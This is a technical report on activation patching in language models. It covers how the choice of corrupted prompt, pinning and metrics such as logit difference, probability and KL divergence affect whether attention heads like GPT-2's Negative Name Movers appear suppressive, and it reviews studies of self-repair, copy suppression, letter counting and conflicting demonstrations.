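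Vaidvanathan and colleagues used ordinary names instead of noise and still found opposite average signs under noising and denoising for six heads, including this one. This head's effect seems to depend on the background even when every word is realistic.

Results on other tasks suggest that noise tends to produce apparent suppressors. On the greater-than task, measured by logit difference, three heads appeared harmful under noise and none did under token replacement. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, four heads at the last position appeared harmful under noise but not under token replacement. Nobody has established what these heads do on clean prompts, so some may be real suppressors that token replacement misses.

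Neither noise nor token replacement consistently produces larger effects. When Zhang and Nanda patched groups of neighbouring MLP layers in a factual recall task, the peak effect was two to five times higher under noise than under token replacement. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the effects were up to four times more concentrated under token replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable word exists, mainly because it gives the model familiar inputs.

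### Corrupting a different word

The same method can find different heads depending on which words it corrupts. In the main IOI experiment, which corrupted the second "John", every combination of corruption and metric missed at least two of the three Name Movers. Zhang and Nanda then corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead, with noise or by replacing them with two random names.

The logit difference now detected all three Name Movers as helpful and heads 10.7 and 11.10 as harmful, under both noise and replacement. It detected no other heads. The S-Inhibition heads no longer appeared in the results, and neither did head 0.10, even under noise. The abnormal result therefore depends on where the noise is added, not just on whether noise is used.

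The results change because "Mary" doesn't appear in the new corrupted prompt. A Name Mover's clean output already contains that name, so inserting it raises its logit. An S-Inhibition head's clean output can only steer attention away from John's position, and the Name Movers have no "Mary" to copy elsewhere in the prompt. In the main experiment, both names were present, so the S-Inhibition heads could strongly affect which one the model predicted.

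Heads 10.7 and 11.10 keep their negative sign whichever words the researcher corrupts, which is stronger evidence of inhibition than a single corrupted prompt could provide. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words to find more of the circuit, but this is just as useful for checking signs.

### Forbidden words

Studies of suppression published in 2026 show how easily a reader can misinterpret these signs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts in which a user forbids a word, as in "Do not use the word 'Paris' in your answer", and then asks for the capital of France. When the model would have given the word with a probability of at least 80% without the instruction, it broke the instruction 44% of the time.

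For each layer, Rana patched the residual stream from a run without the instruction into the run with it. The table shows the change in the forbidden word's probability across 250 prompts.

| Layers | When the model disobeyed | When it obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 0.01 either way | less than 0.01 either way |
| 18–19 | −0.01 to 0.00 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| 20–23 | −0.05 to −0.14 | +0.01 to +0.06 |
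| 24–25 | −0.14 to −0.15 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| 26–27 | −0.11 to −0.14 | +0.24 to +0.38 |

A fall after patching means that the original activation, which here came from the run with the instruction, supported the word more than its replacement did. So the instruction had made the forbidden word more likely than it would have been without the instruction when the model disobeyed, and less likely when the model obeyed.

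The paper's rule for reading signs is backwards, because it treats a fall as evidence that the patched layers normally suppress the word. By that rule, the table would show layers 20 to 27 suppressing the forbidden word in exactly the cases where the model went on to use it. Rana interprets the results correctly in the discussion, so the error doesn't affect the conclusion.

A more serious error affected the first version of the paper, which reported that patching layers 0 to 17 lowered the word's probability by 0.10 to 0.22. Rana later discovered that the code had reused stored activations after earlier patches had altered them, and reran every experiment. In the new results, the effect in those layers is close to zero.

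Even with the right code and the right rule, these signs are weak evidence about individual components, because each patch replaces the whole residual stream, which contains the output of every earlier layer. After layer 27, the last one, only the readout remains. Patching there reproduces the answer the model gives without the instruction, so the effect is just the difference between two output probabilities.

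How Rana grouped the prompts also contributes to the signs of the average effects. Rana chose 50 prompts from each of five ranges of baseline probability, then separated them by whether the model broke the instruction. At any baseline probability, the model disobeys more often when the word is still likely despite the instruction. Separating the prompts this way therefore lowers the average effect in the disobedient group and raises it in the obedient one by itself.

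The near-zero effect in the early layers doesn't show that those layers are irrelevant either. Replacing the stream at every position would have made the rest of the run identical to the run without the instruction, so the effect would have been equally large at every layer. The patch must therefore have left some positions unpatched, and later layers could still get the instruction from them.

A better choice of corrupted prompt would help explain the disobedience. Removing the whole instruction removes both the prohibition and the mention of the word, which probably have opposite effects on whether the model says it. Comparing "Do not use the word 'Paris'" with "Do use the word 'Paris'" would keep the mention and change only the prohibition. Comparing it with "Do not use the word 'Rome'" would keep the prohibition and change the word. If the mention is what makes the model disobey, the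 second comparison should show it.

Rana also measured how much the attention and MLP parts of layer 27 directly add to the forbidden word's logit, using only prompts where the word had a baseline probability of at least 80%. The attention part contributed −1.18 when the model obeyed and −0.78 when it disobeyed. The MLP contributed +9.66 and +12.43, respectively. The attention part therefore lowers the word's logit relative to zero in both groups, even though its patching effect has opposite signs in the two. This is better evidence of a suppressive component, although a single logit can also fall because a component lowers many logits at once.

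### Counting letters

Language models often fail at questions like "The number of p's in apple is". Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, argue that models compute the right count but that late components suppress it. They studied Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and used three kinds of corrupted prompt:

| Corruption | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Right count, clean and corrupted |
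|---|---|---|---|
| Word | a's in "apple" | a's in "ada" | 1 and 2 |
| Letter | a's in "apple" | p's in "apple" | 1 and 2 |
| Both | a's in "apple" | p's in "ada" | 1 and 0 |

They denoised each component and scored it by normalised recovery. Their metric was the logit of the clean prompt's correct count minus the average logit of the two most likely wrong answers. They interpret a negative score as suppression of the correct answer. Their main example is head 4 in layer 32 of Qwen2.5-3B, which consistently scores about −10% to −15%.

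A negative score means only that the head's output supports the right count less on the clean prompt than on the corrupted one. The head may still support "1" on both prompts.

Using three corruptions is better than using one, because a head could have an odd output on any single corrupted prompt. It could also show what the head tracks. In the examples above, changing the word and changing the letter both raise the correct count to 2, so a head that tracks only the count should respond equally to both. Datta and colleagues show the results for each corruption only as heatmaps, without the numbers needed for this comparison. Another control would change the word but keep the count, for example by replacing "apple" with "table".

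Their averaging method makes the sign harder to interpret. They weight each score by its own absolute value so that many small scores don't dilute a few large ones, but this can reverse the sign of the average. Scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 have an ordinary mean of +0.025 but a weighted mean of −0.02. A component that usually helps a little and occasionally hurts by a larger amount can therefore appear suppressive overall.

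Datta and colleagues present the head as support for a separate analysis, in which they read off the model's preferred answer after each layer. In that analysis, the last attention layer of Qwen2.5-3B shifted about 9% of the probability away from the right count. However, the layer-by-layer analysis used prompts the model got wrong, while the patching experiment used prompts where the right count scored higher than the average of the alternatives.

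Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" to almost every prompt. When it is wrong, the right count is usually 2 or 3, so a head that pushes towards "1" suppresses the right answer on those prompts but supports it on prompts where "1" is right. A negative patching score on a prompt where "1" is right therefore doesn't confirm the same mechanism, and a constant push towards "1" would give a score of zero. The head's position doesn't connect the two results either. The paper places it in the final layer, but Qwen2.5-3B has 36 layers.

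The layer-by-layer results may still be right about late suppression. To test this with patching, researchers could use prompts where the correct count is 2 and the model answers "1", and report the unnormalised change in the logit of each number.

### Conflicting demonstrations

The third study deliberately avoided activation patching. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave models a few worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asked them to infer what the question mark stands for. They then corrupted one example so that it followed a different rule, such as subtraction instead of addition. Across two tasks and four models, the corrupted example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points.

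They looked for two groups of heads. Vulnerability heads, mostly in early and middle layers, attend strongly to particular examples and change their output a lot when those examples are corrupted. Susceptible heads, mostly in late layers, give less direct support to the right rule when one example conflicts with the others. A head's susceptibility score is how much more it directly supports the right rule than the wrong one when the examples are clean, minus the same difference when one example conflicts.

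Jiao and colleagues argue that patching can't find the heads that resolve the conflict. Restoring the clean activation of a head that encodes the conflict leaves less for later heads to resolve. The answer improves, so the patched head appears to resolve the conflict. They call such results false positives.

The argument is correct about early heads and total effects. A vulnerability head can have a large denoising effect without resolving anything, because patching in its clean output removes bad evidence before it reaches later heads. The result correctly identifies a head through which the bad example does harm, and is wrong only if taken to show that the head resolves conflicts.

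The argument is much weaker for late heads, which the susceptibility score is meant to find. On the linear account, denoising a head has a direct effect of w·(a − b), where a is its output with clean examples and b is its output with the conflict. If w points from the wrong rule to the right one, this is the susceptibility score. Path patching could measure the same direct effect while excluding effects that pass through later heads. So the argument applies to ordinary patching, which measures total effects, but not to patching in general.

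The susceptibility score has the same weakness that the argument attributes to patching, because it also compares a head's output with what it would be without the conflict. A late head that accurately passes on whatever it receives will score highly when the evidence it receives from earlier heads is bad. Jiao and colleagues found signs of this when masking vulnerability heads lowered the scores of the top susceptible heads more than masking random heads did.

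Nor does a high score mean that a head suppresses the right answer. Three invented heads show why:

| Head | Support for the right rule, clean examples | Support with a conflict | Susceptibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened supporter | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| Head that changes sides | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Constant suppressor | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The head whose support weakens still helps when there is a conflict, and the score does not detect the head that suppresses by a constant amount. In this report's terms, a high score marks a head as supportive relative to the conflicting prompt.

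The masking experiments are better evidence that some of these heads lower accuracy. Jiao and colleagues masked 5, 8 or 10 susceptible heads and measured accuracy only on prompts with a conflicting example. In Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy rose by 8% to 10% in relative terms, while masking random heads lowered it by 1% to 5%. In the three larger models, the gains were between 0.9% and 4.3%, and several were no larger than their reported margins. Masking the same heads on clean examples would show whether they lower accuracy in general or only when an example conflicts.

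A different corrupted prompt would address the original objection more directly. The clean prompt could contain three additions and one subtraction, and the corrupted prompt three subtractions and one addition. Both would then contain a conflict and differ only in which rule has the majority, so patching between them would not remove the need to resolve the conflict. Using these prompts with path patching would show which late heads favour the majority rule and which favour the minority one.

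## Case study: attention heads known to suppress a token

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small look suppressive on the IOI task under both noising and denoising, regardless of which words the researcher corrupts. Researchers have also worked out from head 10.7's weights which tokens it attends to and what it writes, so we can compare its patching effects with a mechanism identified without patching.

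### The Negative Name Movers

Wang and colleagues found both heads by path patching each head's direct path to the logits, using activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Patching most heads barely changed the average logit difference. It fell sharply when they patched the Name Movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and rose sharply when they patched 10.7 and 11.10, which showed that the last two heads were lowering the correct name's logit relative to the other name's.

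Another test measured what the heads write, without patching anything. It multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by the matrix that turns an attended token into the head's output, then converted the result into logits. For the two heads, the name was among the five tokens pushed down most in 98% of 1,000 samples, compared with 12% for an average head. Because this test uses no baseline, the choice of baseline can't explain the suppression it found.

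Wang and colleagues speculated that these Negative Name Movers help the model hedge, since training punishes confident mistakes heavily.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They describe its main role in three steps, using the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should end with "war":

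1. Components in earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will come next, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to the earlier "love", because "love" is the current prediction.
3. The head writes against "love" in the residual stream, which lowers its logit.

With the head ablated, the model ends the phrase with a second "love".

The evidence for the third step comes from the weights. For each token in the vocabulary, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. For 84.70% of tokens, the attended token was among the ten that the head pushed down most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". This percentage counts every token in the vocabulary equally, however often the head acts on it. The result was similar on real text, where a token that received more than 10% of the head's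 attention was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time.

For the second step, they gave the head a predicted token as its query and checked which token it matched most strongly. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was the predicted token itself. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token at the current position, which suggests the head wasn't simply matching copies of the current token. This check was needed because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

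McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's behaviour these steps explain by reducing the head to those steps alone. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced everything else with averages. Measured by KL divergence, the resulting predictions were 76.9% closer to the intact model's than those produced by mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect.

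The explained share depends on the measure. The reduced head reproduced 82% of the average change in loss, but only 45% of the change when gains and losses on individual words couldn't cancel. Similar reductions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so an explained share of 76.9% is less distinctive than it sounds, although no other head scored higher.

What triggers the head is also less well understood than what it outputs. In a stricter test that allowed the head's attention to depend only on how strongly the model was predicting each token, the explained share dropped to 25%. It rose to 61% after McDougall and colleagues counted related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted two extra numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

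### Harmful on IOI, helpful on ordinary text

On OpenWebText, mean-ablating the direct path from head 10.7 to the logits raised the model's loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct next word, so the ablation lowered that probability by about 1% on average. If the metric is the log-probability of the correct word, the head's patching effect is +0.0102, which makes it supportive. On IOI, its noising effect on the logit difference was −1.25, so it counts as inhibitory there.

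The difference in metric doesn't explain the change of sign, since Zhang and Nanda also found the head harmful on IOI when they measured the right answer's probability. The likely explanation is the choice of prompts. Suppose earlier layers give a repeated word a probability of 60% when it really comes next only 30% of the time, and the head lowers the probability to 30%. Treating all other words as one alternative, the losses are:

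| What comes next | Loss without the head | Loss with the head |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated word (30% of cases) | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Another word (70% of cases) | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The IOI dataset contains only cases like the first row, because the copied name is always the right answer. A dataset made only of cases like the second row would show the same head as purely helpful. (The example is original.)

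McDougall and colleagues found that, on real text, head 10.7 harms almost as many predictions as it helps, so its positive average effect is a poor guide to the sign of its effect on a particular prompt. Half of its benefit comes from the 5% of predictions where it has the greatest effect, and 80% of those they sampled from this group met their criteria for copy suppression.

Head 8.10, one of the S-Inhibition heads, supports the right answer on the IOI task. On web text, however, McDougall and colleagues list it among the negative heads because its direct effect makes the model less confident. This effect harms most individual predictions but helps on average.

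Researchers studying narrow tasks can also give one behaviour several names. Earlier work had found "anti-induction" heads, which suppress the token that would continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families on this behaviour and on how much they suppressed the correct name in IOI. Among heads that did both, the two scores were strongly correlated. They concluded that copy suppression explains both behaviours, since in both cases earlier heads predict a token that appears in the text.

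The IOI result doesn't carry over directly to larger models. In Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression on web text and no division into positive and negative heads on IOI.

### What the reference value does to a known suppressor

Because we know roughly what head 10.7 writes, we can predict its direct effect under different reference values. Suppose it lowers whichever name the model is predicting by 1.5 and leaves other names alone. The clean prompt has the names in the order John, Mary, John, and the metric is Mary's logit minus John's. Using the formula w·(a − b) from the linear account:

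| Reference value | What the head writes there | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | −1.5 |
| Three unrelated names | Against neither Mary nor John | −1.5 |
| John, Mary, Mary | Against John | −3 |
| Mary, John, John | Against Mary | 0 |

The third row shows the doubling expected from a swapped prompt. In the last row, the right answer is still Mary, so the head writes the same output on both prompts and patching can't reveal its effect.

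A positive effect would require a reference prompt on which the head writes against Mary more strongly than on the clean one. If earlier heads predicted Mary more confidently there and head 10.7 lowered her logit by 2, its patching effect would be +0.5. The negative sign is stable in published IOI experiments partly because their corrupted prompts usually change the answer to another name or remove it. (These predictions are original, and cover only the direct path.)

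### When there is nothing to suppress

Head 10.7 suppresses a token only if earlier components already predict it. On IOI, most of that prediction comes from the Name Movers, which copy Mary's name into the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues replaced the Name Movers' input to the Negative Name Movers with activations from a sentence with unrelated names. The Negative Name Movers then attended almost equally to Mary and the first John, with Mary ahead by 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

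Denoising can show head 10.7 as inhibitory even when nothing in the corrupted run predicts Mary, because it inserts the head's stored clean output, which pushes against Mary. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, the corrupted background contains no prediction of Mary, yet the head's denoising effect is −1.61, larger in magnitude than its noising effect of −1.25. Denoising therefore tests the effect of the head's clean output and doesn't show whether the head would have produced that output in the corrupted run.

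Head 11.10, which is one layer later and also suppresses copied tokens, may explain why the noising effect is smaller. Without head 10.7's output, the prediction of Mary reaches head 11.10 more strongly, so head 11.10 should suppress it more. Mary's logit then rises by less than head 10.7 was subtracting. On the corrupted background, head 11.10 has no prediction of Mary to respond to, so it can't compensate for the change.

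McDougall and colleagues found the same kind of substitution on web text. Ablating head 10.7's influence on all later components, while leaving its direct effect in place, raised the loss by 0.0016. When they preserved its influence on head 11.10, the loss rose by only 0.0008. Without that influence, head 11.10 suppresses tokens that head 10.7 has already suppressed.

Removing the Name Movers has a different effect from patching head 10.7 because it changes the head's own output. Without their prediction, the head is less likely to attend mainly to Mary. If it attends to both names equally, it lowers both logits by similar amounts. The logit difference then barely changes, which explains why the head's negative effect disappears.

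This doesn't explain why the noising effect becomes positive (+0.27), a reversal that Wang and colleagues also saw in the head's direct effect. The head may then attend to the second John, which the attention comparison above leaves out, and writing against John would increase Mary's lead.

### Why the Name Movers look unimportant

The same dependence reduces the Name Movers' own patching effects. When a researcher ablates the Name Movers, the Negative Name Movers stop lowering the logit for "Mary", which partly offsets the loss of the Name Movers' contribution.

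*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* illustrates this with a component P that adds x to a logit and a later component N that responds by subtracting 0.7x. If x is 1, the net result is 0.3. Removing P also removes N's subtraction, so the result falls to 0. P's measured effect is therefore 0.3, although it directly contributed 1. The paper calls this anti-erasure.

Backup heads produce self-repair in another way. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out all three Name Movers, then looking for heads that raised the logit difference. They kept eight that had an effect above 2% and didn't belong to another group. Four of these closely resemble the Name Movers. The rest are more varied. For instance, head 11.2 attends more to the first John and writes in favour of John. "Backup" therefore describes how a head's effect changes after an ablation rather than a single mechanism.

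McDougall and colleagues compared how the two types of head respond to the Name Movers:

| Type of head | When Name Movers copy a name | Effect on the attended name |
|---|---|---|
| Negative Name Mover | Attends to it more | Lowers its logit |
| Backup Name Mover | Attends to it less | Raises its logit |

Ablating the Name Movers reverses both changes in attention. The negative heads suppress the token "Mary" less and the backup heads copy it more, so the logit difference recovers in both cases.

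To estimate how much each type contributes, every later component's direct contribution to the logit difference was measured before and after the ablation. The two Negative Name Movers accounted for 39% of the total increase, which is net of components whose contributions fell. Because this figure comes from one task in one small model, it doesn't show how often self-repair consists of weaker suppression.

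A researcher can't tell from the total effect alone whether a backup head has started to support the answer or another head has stopped suppressing it. These two mechanisms have different implications for inhibition.

### How large self-repair is

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how each later layer's direct contribution to the model's top answer changed.

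"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" found that after an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more, which the paper calls the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where the response was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

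The response was most predictable for layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how the direct effects changed. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. Almost all of the response to ablating this layer came from MLP layers suppressing less, so "new heads growing" describes it poorly.

Wang and colleagues suggested that models learn self-repair because of dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of the network. But Chinchilla self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair.

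The 70% figure doesn't apply to every head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* ablated individual heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of a single task. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's own contribution, which made a supportive head look suppressive.

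Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation, because ablating a head usually reduces the divisor and so enlarges every remaining contribution. Let L be the right token's logit, d the ablated head's direct contribution and r the old divisor over the new one. If the replacement contributes nothing to that token, then

change in logit = (r − 1)L − r·d

For example, let L be 15 and d be 0.5. If r is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 and the head looks supportive. If r is 1.05, the logit rises by 0.225 and the head looks suppressive, though its direct contribution is the same. (The formula is the paper's, and the numbers are illustrative.)

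The choice of baseline affects how often ablating a head shrinks the normalisation divisor. The paper tested a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens under resampling, 98.75% under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct effect was positive. No attention or MLP layer could have responded to the ablation, so the increase must have come from normalisation.

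The paper estimates that normalisation restores roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It treats this as a rough indication, because dividing by small direct effects produced extreme values that had to be capped. It recommends either freezing the normalisation factor during the experiment or avoiding zero ablation.

### Pinning the components that compensate

A method published in October 2026 goes further and freezes some of the later heads as well. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, patch one set of heads while pinning others further downstream to their values from the starting prompt. In noising, that means their clean values. Since nobody knows in advance which heads will compensate, the method draws many random selections to pin and averages the results. (The paper follows *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and has the same lead author.)

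On IOI in GPT-2 small, pinning reversed the order of the two groups:

| Group | Noising effect | Average effect with pinning |
|---|---|---|
| Name Movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup Name Movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Without pinning, the backups look about five times as important as the Name Movers they back up, but with pinning, the Name Movers have almost twice the effect of the backups.

Pinning every later head would give almost the same measurement as Wang and colleagues' path patching, which also pins the other attention heads. Pinning a random selection gives a mixture of direct and indirect effects. The size of the combined effect depends on how many heads the researcher pins, so a report should state that number along with the reference value.

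Whether 1.16 is a better answer than 0.14 depends on the question. The method comes from the study of actual causation. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so her throw made no difference to whether it broke. To credit her with breaking it, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle.

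McGrath and colleagues had raised the same problem for language models, asking whether responsibility for an answer belongs to the layer that produces it or to the layers that would replace that layer. If we want to know what the model would do without its Name Movers, 0.14 is the right kind of measurement, because the backups do take over in that situation. Pinning instead measures how much the Name Movers contribute while the other heads behave as they did in the intact run, which is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how the model produced its answer.

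Pinning a suppressor can put the model in a state it would not reach on its own. In the example of P and N, pinning N and removing P takes the result from 0.3 to −0.7, because N still subtracts 0.7 even though P's prediction is gone. The drop of 1 correctly measures P's direct contribution. But −0.7 is the wrong forecast of what happens when P fails, because an unpinned N would stop subtracting and the result would be 0.

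Pinning can correct sign errors caused by compensation. For example, pinning all the later heads should make head 9.6's negative noising effect positive, since path patching shows that the head directly supports Mary. Pinning doesn't help when the reference value is uninformative, because it still compares the same two activations. If head 10.7 writes the same thing on both prompts, its effect is zero with or without pinning.

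Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether pinning helps to find circuits. They scored each circuit on how much performance falls when they patch it, how much remains when they patch everything else, and how specific the damage is to the task. Pinning all eligible heads during the search lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity but lowered the other two scores.

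The tests let every unpatched component respond normally, so a search scores well on them if it finds heads whose removal has a large total effect. Pinning is meant to measure something else, so these results don't show that the pinned effects are wrong.

Another approach is to let the backup heads respond and measure how they change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compares each head's behaviour before and after removing the Name Movers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this comparison scored 0.941 at ranking the eight known backups above other heads, while ablating heads one at a time in the intact model scored 0.603.

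Wang and colleagues identified those eight backup heads by removing the Name Movers, so the test favours methods that do the same. But two methods that examined only the model without its Name Movers scored 0.767 and 0.758. Most of the remaining improvement must come from comparing the model with and without its Name Movers to see which heads became more important after the removal.

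## Tests of metrics: how logit difference and other scores hide suppression

A metric reduces the model's whole output, about 50,000 logits in GPT-2, to a single number, and opposing changes can cancel inside it.

### Four heads scored five ways

Suppose that without a certain head, Mary's logit is 5, John's is 3, and all other tokens together weigh as much as one token with a logit of 4. Mary's probability is then 0.67. The head lowers both names' logits by 2. The logit difference is 2 with or without the head, so patching the head has no effect on that metric. But the other tokens' logits haven't changed, so Mary's probability falls to 0.26.

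The table compares this head with three others that act on the same starting logits. All the numbers are original, and the reference value is zero. The last column gives the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the head.

| What the head does | Logit difference | Mary's logit | Mary's log-probability | Mary's probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers Mary and John by 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.94 | −0.41 | 0.47 |
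| Lowers Mary by 1 and John by 3 | +2 | −1 | −0.29 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| Lowers John by 2 | +2 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.06 | 0.05 |
| Lowers every token by 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third heads get the same logit-difference score, although the second makes the model less likely to say "Mary" and the third makes it slightly more likely. Log-probability distinguishes them, but it can't show whether a head helps by promoting the answer or by inhibiting its rivals. The third head raises the log-probability of "Mary" without changing its logit. Heimersheim and Nanda list this as a weakness because promotion and inhibition probably involve different mechanisms.

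A single logit does show whether the head acted on Mary directly, but its zero point is arbitrary. The fourth head scores −2 although it has no effect on the output, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax. Subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary removes this error.

In noising, KL divergence measures distance from the clean output, so no component can look suppressive. The loss in optimal ablation has the same limitation.

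In denoising, the KL divergence score can be negative, because Zhang and Nanda subtract the divergence after the patch from the divergence before it. A negative score means that restoring the component moved the output further from the clean output, and the change could be in the probability of any token. On the greater-than task with token replacement, for example, head 10.7 appeared harmful only under KL divergence, one of their three metrics. Their logit difference compared the years after the starting year with the years before it. The KL result could reflect a change in the probabilities of those years, of the starting year itself (which belongs to neither group), or of words that aren't years.

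Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, also ran into numerical problems with KL divergence. They instead used the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.

### False support from a damaged run

Logit difference can also make a component look supportive when patching it only damages the model. Denoising often starts from a run where the wrong name has the higher logit. Suppose John's logit is 5 in the corrupted run, Mary's is 3, and the other tokens again have a combined logit of 4. A patch disrupts the model so badly that both names' logits drop to 0. The logit difference rises from −2 to 0, so the component gets the same +2 score as if it had raised Mary's logit by 2, even though Mary's probability has fallen from 0.09 to 0.02.

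Heimersheim and Nanda warn about patches that push the output towards uniform. Such a patch lowers the most likely answer the most, and in a corrupted run that is usually the wrong answer.

The same kind of damage also looks like support in noising. The clean run prefers Mary, so flattening its output lowers the logit difference and makes the clean score minus the patched score positive. A positive effect in both noising and denoising therefore doesn't rule out this error. If the damage is large enough, it can hide a real suppressor.

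Flattening can't push the logit difference past zero, so if the clean and corrupted runs score 3.5 and −3.5, flattening alone gives a normalised recovery of at most 0.5. A higher score needs another explanation, but few single heads score that high. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names leaves less to flatten, since neither Mary nor John starts with much of a lead. This prompt helps only with denoising, because noising still starts from a clean run in which Mary has a large lead.

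The simplest check is to report the log-probability of each answer separately. In the example, Mary's falls by 1.6 and John's by 3.6, which shows that the patch didn't promote Mary. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* measures the log-probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers as well as the logit difference. Its experiment denoises 160 prompt pairs in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, in both directions between short-term and long-term answers.

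### The probability floor

With probability as the metric, damage is less likely to look like support, but suppressors can go undetected because probability can't fall below zero. This is why Zhang and Nanda failed to detect head 11.10 by probability when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary". The right answer's average probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so even a head that reduced it to zero would have had an effect of just −0.03.

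Head scores averaged 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to reach −0.027 to pass the two-standard-deviation test, which meant removing about 90% of the answer's remaining probability. Head 11.10 removed nearly three-quarters of it but scored −0.022, so the test missed it. Under Gaussian noise, the answer kept a probability of 0.13, which was enough for the effects of both Negative Name Movers to show.

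Replacing all three names made the problem worse. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005 in the corrupted run, and the probability metric detected neither negative head. Logit difference still detected both.

Log-probability falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, but it has an upper limit, which Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation. Once the right answer is much more likely than the alternatives, raising its logit further hardly changes its log-probability. A head that reduces this excess confidence can therefore lower the logit difference substantially while barely affecting the log-probability.

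Whether a negative head is detected depends on the detection rule as well as the metric. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", probability and KL divergence both missed the two negative heads, whether they used noise or replacement names. KL divergence doesn't have the kind of floor that probability has, but it may have missed the heads because the Name Movers' large positive effects widened the spread between heads and so raised the detection threshold. A head that fails a two-standard-deviation test may still have a clearly negative effect, so the raw values are worth reporting.

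### When probability reverses an average

Probability responds most to a change in logits when the model is undecided. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. This can reverse the sign of an average. Suppose only two answers are possible, and a head has these effects on two prompts:

| | Logit difference without the head | With the head | Right answer's probability without the head | With the head |
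|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Prompt 2 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The average effect is −0.5 by logit difference and +0.09 by probability. The head does more harm than good in logits, but its help comes where the model is undecided and its harm where the model has confidence to spare. (This example is original too.)

Dividing by the starting probability creates a different bias. Zhang and Nanda examined a metric from earlier work on arithmetic that averages the relative changes in the right and wrong answers' probabilities. With token replacement, the right answer usually starts with a tiny probability, so its relative change is very large and dominates the average. Relative changes also overstate support compared with suppression, because a probability can rise many times over but can't fall by more than 100%. A head that doubles the right answer's probability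 on one prompt and halves it on another has an average relative effect of +25%, although the two changes cancel in log-probability.

### Comparing the right answer with several wrong ones

Multiple-choice questions have more than one wrong answer to subtract. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, asked small language models to answer exam questions as, for example, a "good student" or an "Asian student". They denoised components using pairs of prompts that differed only in the persona, and scored each component by

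change in the right option's logit − change in the average logit of all four options

They chose this score because a component can support the right answer by lowering the logits of wrong ones, which the right answer's logit alone would not show. An ordinary logit difference would also show this, but only for the wrong answer it includes.

The average includes the right option, but this doesn't affect the sign of the score, because the score is always three-quarters of the change in the right option's lead over the average wrong option. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses the second version, subtracting the average logit of nine alternative confidence levels from the logit of the model's original choice.

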